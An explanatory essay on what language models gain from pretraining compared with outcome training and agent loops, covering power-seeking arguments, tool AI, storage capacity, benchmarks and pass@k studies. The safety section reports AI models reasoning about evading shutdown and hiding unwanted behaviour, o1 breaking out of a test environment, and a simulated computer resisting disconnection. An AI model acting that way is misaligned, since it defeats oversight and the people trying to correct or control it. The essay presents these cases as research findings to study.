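# Superhuman breadth of knowledge from pretraining and what it enables without agency

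## How pretraining differs from outcome training and agency

A large language model is a neural network that has learned to produce text by training on a very large body of human writing. Current models answer questions in pharmacology, contract law, medieval history and many other fields at or near the level of a specialist, and no single person covers the same range. Most of this breadth comes from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model only predicts text. Developers then train the model further, to converse and to get results, and often connect it to software through which it can act. Finding out what broad knowledge achieves by itself therefore requires separating it from the effects of the later training and the software.

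### From predicting text to acting

Pretraining teaches a model to predict text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. If the training text contains the sentence "Aspirin blocks the enzyme cyclooxygenase", the model receives the first four words and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. If the true next token is "cyclo" and the model gave it a probability of 0.05, the penalty is the negative natural logarithm of 0.05, about 3.0. At a probability of 0.8, the penalty would have been about 0.2. An optimisation procedure then adjusts the network's parameters (its internal numerical settings) so that "cyclo" becomes slightly more probable after those words. Over a whole text, training reduces the sum of −log p(next token | all earlier tokens). The same procedure runs on the next document, which may be a tax ruling or a knitting pattern. The model picks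 up some pharmacology because it makes sentences like the one about aspirin easier to predict, even though nobody set out to teach it the subject.

A base model is a model that has been pretrained but not trained further. It only continues text, so it may follow a question with the answer or with more questions, as in an exam paper.

Chat tuning is a small amount of further training that makes a model follow instructions and answer the way people prefer. It usually begins with supervised tuning, where the model learns to predict example answers much as it learned to predict text in pretraining. Next, in preference tuning, raters compare pairs of answers, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely.

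Outcome training is reinforcement learning that rewards a model for the result it reaches, such as a correct proof, a passing test or a changed mind. In mathematics a program can check the final answer, and in coding it can run the tests. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) write the objective for this automatically checked kind as the expected score that a verifier gives to the model's own answers. The main change from pretraining, in which the model only has to match existing text, is that the model now produces the text itself. Training then strengthens whatever led to a good score. Redwood Research's *The behavioral selection model* describes reinforcement learning as a process that selects patterns of thought by the behaviour they cause.

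An agent is a model run in a loop that chooses and takes actions over many steps towards a goal. A surrounding program reads the model's output as a command (search for this, run that code, send this message), carries it out, adds the result to the model's input and asks for the next command. Outcome training is part of how a model is made, whereas the loop is a way of running it and need not change its parameters. A developer could therefore put a base model in such a loop, though it would work badly, or ask a heavily outcome-trained model for a single answer. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) treats agency as a matter of degree that depends on intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances, meaning the range of actions open to the system.

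Chat tuning and outcome training overlap, because a rater's approval is itself an outcome and preference tuning pushes a model towards whatever earns it. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2024), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, note that human feedback rewards a model for appearing harmless as well as for being useful. But a rater who likes a diet plan has only read it, not followed it for six months, so a fluent mistake can score as well as good advice. Preference tuning is best thought of as a weak form of outcome training that optimises the impression an answer makes without measuring its effects in the world.

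### Where a pull towards power would come from

These distinctions matter for safety because of an argument that predates language models. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to improve themselves, protect their goals from modification, protect themselves from harm and acquire resources, unless designers explicitly counteract those tendencies. He restated the argument briefly in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), using the example of a system whose goal is to play chess well. If better algorithms would improve its play, it has a reason to improve its algorithms. He thought the same logic applied to anything trying to accomplish something, including companies and bacteria.

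In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) gave the idea its usual name, the instrumental convergence thesis. An agent whose goal extends some way into the future can often help achieve it by acting later, but only if the agent still exists then. So it has a reason to go on existing, even if it places no value on its own survival. Similar reasoning applies to keeping its present goals. Bostrom also presented an orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal.

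Both arguments start from a system that already has a goal, but it is unclear whether a model that has learned to predict text has one. Bostrom's working definition of intelligence is "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", and a system may have some of these abilities without the others. Pretraining directly trains prediction. Later writers disagree about how much planning and means-ends reasoning a model learns along with it.

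Harris (2026) argues in *Power seeking agents will likely be developed* that the tendency to seek power comes from optimisation for outcomes. Suppose a model could make the rest of a page easier to predict by choosing an odd word now. Pretraining never rewards that choice, because the page is already written and the calculation treats the earlier words as constants. The model is "consequence-blind" in the sense that pretraining does not reward it for influencing what comes next. Outcome training credits each step according to how much it raised the final reward, so steps that secure access, money or time are rewarded whenever those help. Harris expects this effect to grow with the share of computing power spent on reinforcement learning, the length of the tasks, and how much general problem-solving they demand.

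Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, argued in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that training on pure prediction should yield "a predictor, not an agent". He thought this had held through a great deal of scaling, and his estimate of the chance that pretraining alone causes a catastrophic problem fell from 5–10% to 1–5% in about two years. He had earlier put the risk from outcome training over long tasks in the world at 20–25%. Such training remained his chief worry, and he thought developers had barely begun it.

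The rival view is that the tendency comes from intelligence itself, or at least from the kind of intelligence that does difficult new things. The 2024 report *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes* argues that hard, novel science involves obstacles nobody could list beforehand. A system that reliably gets past them must keep choosing steps by whether they lead to the result, so it behaves as though it were pursuing the result, however it was trained. If that is right, leaving out the reward only postpones the problem until the predictor becomes good enough. *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on the dangers of superintelligence, adds that AI systems tend to become more driven as training makes them more effective. One of its examples is OpenAI's o1 breaking out of a test environment to fix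 a broken test. But o1 had gone through outcome training, so the episode fits both views equally well.

Paul Christiano, replying to Soares under *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, accepted that more powerful systems are more likely to behave as if they want things, but thought Soares had overstated the link between such wanting and success at long tasks. They seem to disagree about whether hard intellectual work can be done as a series of separate good answers, joined up by people or simple procedures. Little of this applies to a model that recalls or combines what it has read and then stops. Someone who thinks the danger comes from intelligence can accept that a very knowledgeable question-answerer has no goals, and still deny that it could do original science without acquiring them.

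Experiments have not settled much. Alparslan and colleagues gave the same 76 tasks to sixteen successive versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think, a small model whose developers published versions from several stages of its training. A judge model scored each reply for reasoning such as evading shutdown or hiding unwanted behaviour. The share of replies with such reasoning was 25% after supervised tuning and 38% after preference tuning, then peaked at 46% early in outcome training and ended at 12%. This counts against the expectation that outcome training raises the figure steadily. But the rewards came from self-contained problems with checkable answers, which are very different from the business-running tasks that concern Hubinger. The height of the peak is also doubtful, since a second judge model agreed with the first on only 55% of replies there, compared with 88% for the final version. The study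 also left out the base model, so it did not test the claim about pretraining.

### Knowledge without goals: tool AI and Scientist AI

Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the best-known early case for a system that has extensive knowledge but doesn't pursue goals. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), he criticised an AI risk research organisation for assuming that advanced AI would be an agent. His model was Google Maps, which scores possible routes, displays the best one and leaves the driving to the user. Both a tool and an agent could start by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given a fixed set of data. The agent would then take that action, while the tool would present it in a form that a person could inspect. The tool would also report if more data would improve the calculation. Karnofsky saw no reason to expect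 such software to deceive people, and he thought it was the natural default because nearly all existing software could run that way.

A pretrained language model only partly fits this picture. It produces information and leaves the acting to others, but it does not list candidate actions with visible scores, and the computation behind an answer is far harder to inspect than a route on a map. It therefore does not automatically have the transparency that Karnofsky counted on.

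The best-known reply, Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, concerns stability more than safety. Its first argument is economic. If human review takes up half the time of every decision, no improvement in the software can more than double the pace, and as the software gets better, the reviewer becomes the main cost. In chess played by human–computer teams, people went from choosing the moves to mostly adding errors sometime around 2007. The second argument is that a system that can choose which data to learn from, how long to compute and which experiment to run will learn better than one that passively takes what it is given. An agent can also answer without acting, so with enough experience to know when to do that, it should at least match a tool AI.

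Karnofsky had anticipated part of this. He answered that if people build agents in a race for power, the remedy is security measures against reckless builders. He may be right, but he concedes that the pressure exists, and in 2025 Bengio and colleagues described the leading companies as focused on building general-purpose agents. The evidence for Gwern's claim about learning is more mixed. Language models gained their breadth by predicting fixed text, without choosing actions, although outcome training has since added a good deal on problems with checkable answers. Stuart Armstrong's *Tools want to become agents* describes another route from tool to agent. If someone asks a tool AI for the best plan to reach a goal with the available resources, those resources include the AI itself, so the best plan may well be to have the AI pursue the goal directly.

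Bengio and colleagues revived the idea of a goalless system in a design they call Scientist AI. It would have two parts, a world model that generates theories to explain observations and an inference machine that answers questions with probabilities derived from those theories. Given a medical question, a base model produces what a person might plausibly write next. A Scientist AI would treat human writing as evidence to explain, consider that the writer might be mistaken or lying, and report how likely the claim is to be true. To keep its forecasts from influencing the events they concern, it would answer as if it did not exist or had no effect on the world. Bengio and colleagues propose using it in research and as a guardrail that estimates the harm from another system's proposed actions. Their 2025 paper is a research plan, so it describes what they hope the system would do and reports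 no measurements of one. The system could also easily be turned into an agent if someone repeatedly asked it what to do to reach a goal, acted on the answer and fed in what happened.

The reason for preferring explanation to imitation also applies to pretraining. Human writing is full of people who pursue goals. They bargain, scheme, flatter and try to stay alive, and a model that predicts their words well must represent their goals. If a base model is given the first half of a thriller in which a ship's computer learns that the crew will disconnect it, a likely continuation has the computer resisting, even though the model was never rewarded for results. Bereska and Gavves describe prediction-trained models as simulators in which agents may appear by accident, or deliberately through later reinforcement learning. Harris agrees, but argues that such a model shows power-seeking only as far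 as its text or prompt represents it. That limit is less reassuring once an agent loop turns the character's lines into commands. Avoiding outcome training therefore removes one pressure towards goal-directed behaviour, but doesn't prove that the behaviour is absent.

### Four kinds of evidence

Results from base models show most directly what broad knowledge can achieve alone, because these models are trained only to predict text. These results are also the scarcest, because the developers of the strongest models seldom release the base versions. A success is easy to interpret, but a failure doesn't necessarily mean the model lacks the knowledge, since it may have the knowledge and still continue the text in a useless direction.

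A chat-tuned model answers the questions it is given, and light tuning probably didn't supply much of its knowledge across dozens of fields. Its successes at recall can therefore be credited mostly to pretraining. Crediting pretraining requires more caution when the measured result is close to what the tuning rewarded. For example, if a chat-tuned model persuades people, some of the effect may come from training to please them.

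When an outcome-trained model answers once, without tools, the knowledge still has to come from inside the model, but the reasoning that organises it may depend heavily on reinforcement learning. Such results are best used as a rough upper limit on what a base model could do. If the outcome-trained model fails at a task because it lacks some ability, a base model trained on the same text would probably fail too, but a success does not show how much the pretrained knowledge contributed.

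An agent with tools can look up a fact it never learned, run a calculation, notice a mistake and try again. Its successes are therefore the weakest evidence of broad knowledge from pretraining, unless the experimenters also tested the same model without tools or the chance to retry.

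## How much a model stores, and how its range compares with a person's

A model that can't look things up can use only what its parameters store about aspirin or contract law. Each fact is spread across many parameters. Training on a sentence adjusts a great many of them slightly, and the next document adjusts many of the same ones, so a single encounter with a fact has a small effect that later text can erase. If the fact appears again in a textbook, a leaflet and a forum post, the adjustments those texts have in common add up.

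Varied wording in the training text matters as well as repetition. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, describe an earlier finding about models that had seen only one fixed paragraph on each person. These models could recite the paragraph but could answer almost no questions about the person, even after training on questions about other people.

Models may also store facts outside their feed-forward layers, the parts of the network that process each token separately. Researchers often place facts in these layers, and Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, describes them as a kind of lookup memory. But when Allen-Zhu and Li trained models without any feed-forward layers for long enough, the attention layers alone stored just as much. They also found that removing the last layer from a model near its storage capacity could erase far more than that layer's share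 of the knowledge.

### Bits per parameter

A bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely options, so naming one city out of 200 takes log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits. Allen-Zhu and Li invented up to 20 million people, gave each a random birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer, and wrote their biographies from stock sentences. Each person's details came to about 47.6 bits, not counting the name. Because the details were random, a model could not infer them and had to store them.

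Allen-Zhu and Li trained models of 1 million to 500 million parameters on these biographies alone, then checked the probability p that a model gave to each correct detail. If a detail has D possible values, the model has stored roughly log₂(D × p) bits of it. There are 200 possible cities, so a model has stored all 7.6 bits of a city if p is 1, and none if p is 1/200, which is chance. They added up the bits, including those for the names, and divided by the number of parameters. With 1,000 exposures to each fact, the best models stored at least 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. With 100 exposures, the most any model stored was about 1 bit per parameter. An exposure is one statement of the fact in any wording, so a single pass through a large web crawl might contain a million exposures to the capital of the United States.

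The figure of 2 bits per parameter comes from very clean conditions, and it is better read as a ceiling than as an estimate of what a commercial model holds, because ordinary web text contains plenty of material that never recurs. When seven-eighths of the training text consisted of biographies that hardly ever recurred, capacity for the useful facts fell about twentyfold, with each useful fact seen 100 times. When a special marker was placed in front of the useful text, capacity fell only about twofold, apparently because the marker let the model distinguish the text worth learning from.

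Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, got a higher figure from a different experiment. They trained models of up to 20 million parameters on random strings of 64 tokens. Each token came from a vocabulary of 2,048 and so carried 11 bits, which gave each string 64 × 11 = 704 bits. A string that a model has memorised can be encoded in fewer bits using that model, and they measured memorisation by the number of bits saved. As they added strings, the total saving rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter with 32 bits of precision instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83.

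Using real text, Morris and colleagues separated what a model learns about a particular passage from general patterns that would help with any similar text. Once the data exceeded a model's capacity, the model retained less about each passage and got better at predicting text it had never seen. One explanation they offer is that a model without room for every passage has to use the same parameters for what the passages share. If so, running out of capacity is part of how a model learns general patterns.

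The two figures don't conflict. Morris and colleagues measured raw storage of arbitrary strings, with nothing else to learn. Allen-Zhu and Li counted only the facts, though the model also had to learn the sentences around them, and they confirmed that most of the facts could be recovered by asking the model questions. Neither figure holds for every model. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits per parameter for another small transformer, which had to memorise random labels.

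### A billion bits in a human memory

At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits. Allen-Zhu and Li believe this is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks, though their comparison relies on an estimated word count (about 20 billion) and an assumption that each word carries less than a bit of knowledge.

The usual human figure comes from *How Much Do People Remember?* by the psychologist Thomas Landauer (1986), which used several methods to estimate what an adult retains from experience. All of them gave about a billion bits. *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (Merkle, 1988) explains the main one. In the experiments Landauer analysed, people read text, looked at pictures or listened to music, and took a test minutes or days later. Often a second group took the same test without having seen the material. The difference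 between the groups, divided by the time spent learning, came to about two bits per second for every kind of material. At sixteen waking hours a day, that makes 42 million bits a year, or a billion in 24 years if nothing is forgotten.

So the 7-billion-parameter model could hold about fourteen times Landauer's figure, or seven times at the rate for facts seen 100 times. The largest model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, has 1.6 trillion parameters. The same multiplication gives more than 3 trillion bits for that model, but this extrapolates far beyond the original result, which came from models of at most half a billion parameters.

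The comparison is also loose because it sets what people demonstrably remember against the most a model could hold. Estimates of the brain's capacity based on the number of synapses in the cortex reach about 10¹³ bits, according to *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition* (Mollica and Piantadosi, 2019). Landauer speculated that this surplus capacity makes human recall so flexible, and his 1988 reply to a critic was titled *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities*. The contents differ too. The billion bits in Landauer's estimate include faces, tunes and the way to the station, but not skills such as riding a bicycle. Mollica and Piantadosi put everything an adult knows about the English language at 12.5 million bits, about 1% of Landauer's total.

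Time probably limits how much a person knows more than storage capacity does. Someone reading 250 words a minute, eight hours a day, for sixty years would get through about 2.6 billion words. DeepSeek trained its largest model on 33 trillion tokens.

### One field against many

Human scores on GPQA, a set of hard multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, give an idea of how narrow human expertise is. Specialists in the relevant field got 65% right, while skilled people from other fields got 34% even though they could search the web, according to Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark*, a results page from a firm that tests models. Each question has four options, so blind guessing gets 25%. If people either know an answer or guess evenly among n options, a score s corresponds to knowing a share (s − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n) of the answers. By this estimate, the specialists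 knew about 53% of the answers, and the people from other fields could find or already knew about 12%.

SuperGPQA extends the idea to 285 graduate disciplines, with about ten options for most questions. A polymath who scored 90% in twenty of those disciplines and guessed in the rest would get about 16% overall. *DeepSeek-V4* gives scores for three base models, which makes it unusually good evidence about pretraining:

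| Test (% correct) | V3.2 base, 671 billion parameters | V4-Flash base, 284 billion | V4-Pro base, 1.6 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple choice, 57 subjects) | 87.8 | 88.7 | 90.1 |
| SuperGPQA | 45.0 | 46.5 | 53.9 |
| SimpleQA Verified (short factual answers) | 28.3 | 30.1 | 55.2 |
| FACTS Parametric (factual recall) | 27.1 | 33.9 | 62.6 |

Another 2026 report, *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, reports that a base model with 120 billion parameters scored 47.65% on SuperGPQA. That model wrote out its reasoning before answering, so the scores are not strictly comparable. These results put base models far beyond the range of any one person, though none of them amounts to specialist level in 285 disciplines.

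The label "base" has also become less exact. Many developers now end pretraining with mid-training, a phase in which they train the model on selected material. DeepSeek included records of agents at work. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes mixing in instruction data, after which the base model followed instructions about as well as fully tuned models usually do. Such data probably adds little knowledge of agronomy or canon law, but it may well improve how a model handles test questions.

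Humanity's Last Exam, the best-known test of expert-level range, has 2,500 questions across mathematics, the sciences and the humanities. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) describes the test, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built with a large group of contributors because models were already passing 90% on older tests such as MMLU. At launch the best model, OpenAI's o1, scored 8.3%, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam*, which puts human experts at around 90% in their own fields. By October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led Artificial Analysis's ranking with 61.4%.

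Both are outcome-trained models that reason at length before they answer, so the rise reflects better reasoning as well as wider knowledge. Scores also started low partly because the organisers removed any question that a leading model could already answer (Texas A&M, 2026). Even so, it is hard to imagine one person getting near 61% on the whole exam.

A model can know about many fields without knowing them equally well. *Encyclo-K* (2025) breaks scores down into eleven disciplines. The outcome-trained GPT-5.1 scored between 51% in history and 74% in philosophy, and the chat-tuned Kimi-K2-Instruct between 30% in agriculture and 57% in philosophy. A person would presumably score well in one or two disciplines and very low in the rest.

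### Why rare facts come last

In DeepSeek's results, the 1.6-trillion-parameter model beats the 284-billion-parameter one by less than two points on MMLU but by 25 points on SimpleQA Verified. MMLU mostly tests material that many textbooks repeat, which the smaller model had already learned. The extra parameters seem to store mainly facts that appear in only a few places.

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, tested this pattern by asking 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. Some topics had millions of publications and others fewer than fifty. An automated system then checked every title, author, year and journal. For 16 models with known sizes, and with any reasoning mode switched off, the quality of recall followed

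quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ),

where P is the number of parameters, S is the number of publications on the topic, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The other three letters are constants fitted to the data. Within the Llama family, ten times the parameters added about 0.22 to the quality score. Across families, ten times the publications added about 0.08. The formula accounted for 60% of the variation overall and for 74–94% within single families.

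Smith and colleagues attribute the curve to interference between stored facts. A network has to represent more facts than it has independent directions, so the facts overlap, and recalling one brings some interference from the others. Repetition strengthens a fact's signal, and a larger network has less interference. A model can recall a rare fact only if it is large enough for the fact's signal to exceed the interference. A smaller model often makes up a plausible answer instead, which is one source of hallucination. The data fit this account, though other mechanisms could produce the same curve.

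Li used the relationship in reverse to estimate the size of models whose developers keep it secret. His 1,400 questions cover seven levels of obscurity. Many ask for the year an institution was founded, or for a little-known computer scientist's subfield and one real piece of that person's work. Across 93 models of known size, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, accuracy rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of size, so a model's score can be used to estimate its size. The 90% margin is about threefold either way, which means an estimate of 1 trillion parameters covers a range from about 330 billion to 3 trillion. Safety tuning can lower an estimate, because a refusal to discuss a person looks the same as a lack of knowledge about them. Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, instead uses memorised passages of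 well-known texts and gets lower bounds on size.

Li also argues that better training methods cannot compress facts of this kind, since nothing else a model has learned implies the year a particular bridge club was founded. Across 100 models with known release dates, newer ones recalled no more for their size than older ones. DeepSeek's results complicate this slightly. V4-Flash scores slightly higher than V3.2 on SimpleQA Verified with less than half the parameters, and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports a base model that matches V4-Pro's world knowledge with a third of V4-Pro's parameters. But the later model has another 196 billion parameters in a separate memory module, which brings it closer to half of V4-Pro's size, and it trained on 45 trillion tokens. Neither case exceeds the limit on bits per parameter. If the larger models were far below capacity, a smaller one could catch up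 by training on better text.

### What a multiple-choice score leaves out

A base model cannot reliably follow an instruction to pick an answer, so testers read its choice from probabilities. *Project Greenhouse* (2026) describes the standard procedure, in which testers show the model five solved examples and then the question, and take whichever letter from A to D it rates most likely. A model that has learned nothing still scores about 25%. On SuperGPQA, guessing scores only about 10%, and the correction used above for GPQA lowers V4-Pro's score from 53.9% to about 49%. This correction doesn't account for partial knowledge, which also inflates scores because ruling out two wrong options on a four-option question doubles the chance of guessing correctly.

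Models can score much higher on multiple-choice questions when the prompt lists the options. *Think Twice* (2026) tested small base models, one of which scored 74.6% on MMLU in the usual format but 48.0% in cloze form, where the options are not shown and the tester compares the probabilities the model assigns to the text of each answer. Some of that gap is an artefact, because a correct answer in unusual words gets a low probability and some questions make little sense without the options. But recognising an answer is also easier than producing it, for both models and students.

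Contamination is harder to correct for. If a test's questions and answers are in the training text, a high score may reflect memory of the test. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* page describes removing questions that a model could answer with web search but not without it, if a person confirmed that the answer was easy to find. That helped when the exam was new, but the questions have been public since. Developers can also tune a model to a test's style without seeing its answers, and the University of Sydney (2026) argues that this exam has become a target for such tuning. *Encyclo-K* tries to avoid the problem by assembling new questions from a stock of separate statements, so a memorised answer key is of little use.

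*Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tests models without multiple-choice options. Its questions cover obscure facts with more than one verified account, and the model must answer without sources or tools. An answer gets full marks only if it includes every verified account and nothing false. An answer that includes only some of the accounts, without error, counts as partial recall, which a multiple-choice test cannot record.

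## Getting knowledge out of a model, and what outcome training adds

A model's score depends on what it knows and on elicitation, which means getting the model to show what it knows. If testers elicit a base model's knowledge badly, they underestimate what it learned in pretraining and credit that knowledge to later training that only helped the model answer properly.

### Ways to elicit a base model

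The simplest way to get knowledge out of a model is to put worked examples in the prompt. Given four solved problems and a fifth question, a base model will most likely continue with a solution in the same form. This doesn't change the model's parameters. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested this method on a small mathematics model. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, examples raised the model's accuracy from 39.6% to 74.8%. Outcome training without examples raised it to 76.0%, so the examples recovered 97% of the gain from training. On the harder problems of MATH-500, they recovered only 36% of the gain from training.

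In step-by-step prompting, the user asks the model to write out its working. The network does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so a model that answers at once can do very little calculation first. If it writes the steps down, each one becomes input for the next. Even a small cue can help. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, forced a base model with 4 billion parameters, Qwen3-4B-Base, to begin every answer with "Alright", as its outcome-trained version regularly does. Its accuracy on 120 problems from AIME, a difficult American school competition, rose from 10.0% to 13.2%. Forcing "Alright, I" raised it to only 11.6%, so the exact wording matters.

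With likelihood scoring, the model doesn't have to write anything. The tester supplies several texts, such as two versions of a sentence about a drug, and checks which one the model finds least surprising. The usual measure is perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σ log p(token | all earlier tokens)),

where T is the number of tokens in the text. This is the average penalty from pretraining, turned back into a number of options. If a model gives every token a probability of 1/4, the perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Suppose "the drug lowers blood pressure" has a perplexity of 7 and the same sentence with "raises" has 9. The tester then counts the model as favouring "lowers". This can reveal knowledge in a model that would never give a straight answer, but familiar phrasing also lowers perplexity, so the texts should differ only in the claim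 at issue. Someone must also have thought of the right answer already, because the method can only compare texts that exist.

A small amount of chat tuning makes a model give usable answers by default. In one of Du and colleagues' examples, a model correctly worked out the answer, 7, but got no marks because it left out the tags that the grading program required. A little tuning can fix formatting errors like this without teaching the model any arithmetic.

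### Counting success over many tries

Models usually pick each token partly at random, so the same question can get a different answer each time. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each try independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model with a 2% chance per try on every problem would therefore score about 2% on pass@1, 73% on pass@64 and 99% on pass@256.

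A tester could sample exactly k answers to each problem and see whether any is right, but the result would vary a lot from run to run. The standard estimator uses a larger sample. The tester draws n answers, where n is at least k, counts the c correct ones and calculates

pass@k = average over problems of [1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)],

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k answers that contain no correct one. With four answers, one of them correct, there are six possible pairs, and three of those contain only wrong answers. Pass@2 for that problem is therefore 50%.

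In the 2% case, about five of the 256 answers would be right, and someone must pick them out. A set of tests can do this for a programming problem. Mathematics benchmarks come with an answer key, but a person with a real question doesn't have one. A common substitute is majority voting, which takes the most frequent answer, but it fails whenever a wrong answer is more common than the right one. In Zhang, Lu and colleagues' experiment, the 4-billion-parameter base model found at least one right answer in 16 tries for 30% of the AIME problems, but majority voting picked the right answer for only about 17%. The outcome-trained version scored 19% with a single try.

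### Do base models catch up?

Pass@k is central to the dispute over what outcome training adds. If the training only makes a model give more often the correct answers that the base model already gives sometimes, the base model should solve the same problems with enough tries. If the training teaches something new, the trained model should stay ahead however many tries both get.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, made this comparison for mathematics, programming and reasoning about images. In mathematics, they compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions that had gone straight from pretraining to outcome training. The trained versions did better on the first try, but the base models generally caught up and then passed them within tens or hundreds of tries. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter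 base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 tries. A 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems at least once, while its trained version solved 19, all among those 23. The programming and image results followed the same pattern, but they are weaker evidence about pretraining because the starting models were already tuned.

Yue and colleagues' explanation is that outcome training can reinforce only what a model already produces. A common algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of answers to each problem and compares each answer's reward with the group average. If every answer is wrong, every reward is zero, and the model learns nothing from that problem. Meanwhile, training on other problems makes the model favour approaches that often work over rarer ones that a few problems need. In one run, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% between steps 150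 and 450, while pass@256 fell from 66.3% to 64.3%. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) likewise traces such losses to problems that the base model solves only occasionally.

Later tests found a similar crossover, including a small one in *What Broke & Why* (2026) with a 14-billion-parameter model and 30 problems. Zhang, Lu and colleagues drew hundreds of answers to each of their 120 AIME problems:

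| Problems solved at least once (%) | 1 try | 4 tries | 16 tries | 64 tries | 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, base | 10.3 | 20.8 | 31.0 | 43.3 | 61.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, outcome-trained | 19.8 | 29.6 | 39.4 | 51.9 | 61.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, base | 19.8 | 27.3 | 38.6 | 50.2 | 68.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, outcome-trained | 28.3 | 42.6 | 50.1 | 57.4 | 66.8 |

At both sizes, one try by the trained model succeeded about as often as four by the base model, provided that someone could pick out the right answer. The lead at 256 tries is small, and the base model doesn't always have it. When Yue and colleagues compared six training algorithms on MATH-500, all six trained models scored slightly higher than the base model at 256 tries (96.4–97.4% against 96.2%).

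Lucky guesses could explain part of the base models' success. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so someone guessing at random would hit the right one within 256 tries about 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's solutions to the AIME problems that were hardest for it. They judged that five of the six clear cases included at least one valid chain of reasoning, though they may have been a little generous. One of the two solutions they print as correct uses a sound method but adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024. It then subtracts 805 instead of 905, and the answer is right only because the two mistakes cancel.

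They also measured the base model's perplexity on the trained model's solutions. It was low, which suggests that the base model tends to write solutions of this kind, but the test covered only two problems.

Du and colleagues found 29 GSM8K problems that a mathematics base model with 1.5 billion parameters got wrong when it always chose its most likely token, but got right after outcome training. When they sampled the base model 64 times on each problem, it solved all 29. This fits Yue and colleagues' account, but the problems were never far beyond the base model's ability. Its average success rate on them was 23.5% per try, and it solved 60% of them within four tries.

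### Where outcome training goes further

Nobody outside the developers knows exactly what these base models were trained on, so it is hard to tell which problems were new to them. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this by pretraining their own 100-million-parameter models on artificial arithmetic word problems that took between 2 and 10 operations to solve. They then gave copies of the model outcome training on problems of various lengths, and counted a solution as correct only if every step was right.

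Outcome training raised pass@1 on problems of the original length but left pass@128 unchanged, as Yue and colleagues would predict. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could occasionally solve, did raise pass@128, by up to 42 points. It improved on those problems and also on problems with 15 to 20 operations, where the base model had almost never succeeded. Training on problems that were far too hard helped little because the model rarely earned a reward.

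Outcome training still depended on what pretraining had covered. In a second experiment, Zhang, Neubig and Yue tested whether models could apply their skills to problems with a different kind of story. Outcome training failed if the new kind made up none or 0.1% of the pretraining text. With about 1%, all of it simple two-operation problems, outcome training succeeded even on problems with 20 operations. Ordinary pretraining text contains a good deal of school and competition mathematics, so the models Yue and colleagues tested had already been trained on most of what those tests require. This may be why they saw so little new ability.

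In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) tried a task that pretraining could hardly have covered. They invented a small programming language for solving puzzles in Manufactoria, an old browser game about sorting robots by the coloured tape they carry, and explained the language in the prompt. Their starting model, a chat-tuned Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters, solved none of the test puzzles in one family, even with 128 tries at each. Ordinary outcome training failed too, because every attempt earned zero reward.

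They then gave partial credit for each test case that a program passed. This soon stopped helping, and the model still wrote fully correct programs less than 1% of the time, but the all-or-nothing reward could now reinforce those rare successes. After about 450 more steps with almost no visible progress, the success rate rose abruptly, and the final model solved every test puzzle.

The starting model failed all 12,800 attempts at 100 test puzzles, which puts its average success rate below about 1 in 4,000. The rise from there to 100% is hard to describe as making a familiar answer more frequent. But on a harder family of puzzles, the model stayed at zero even with partial credit. In a separate task, writing programs to simulate bouncing balls, trained models could combine skills they had practised separately, but almost always failed when a problem needed a different kind of solution.

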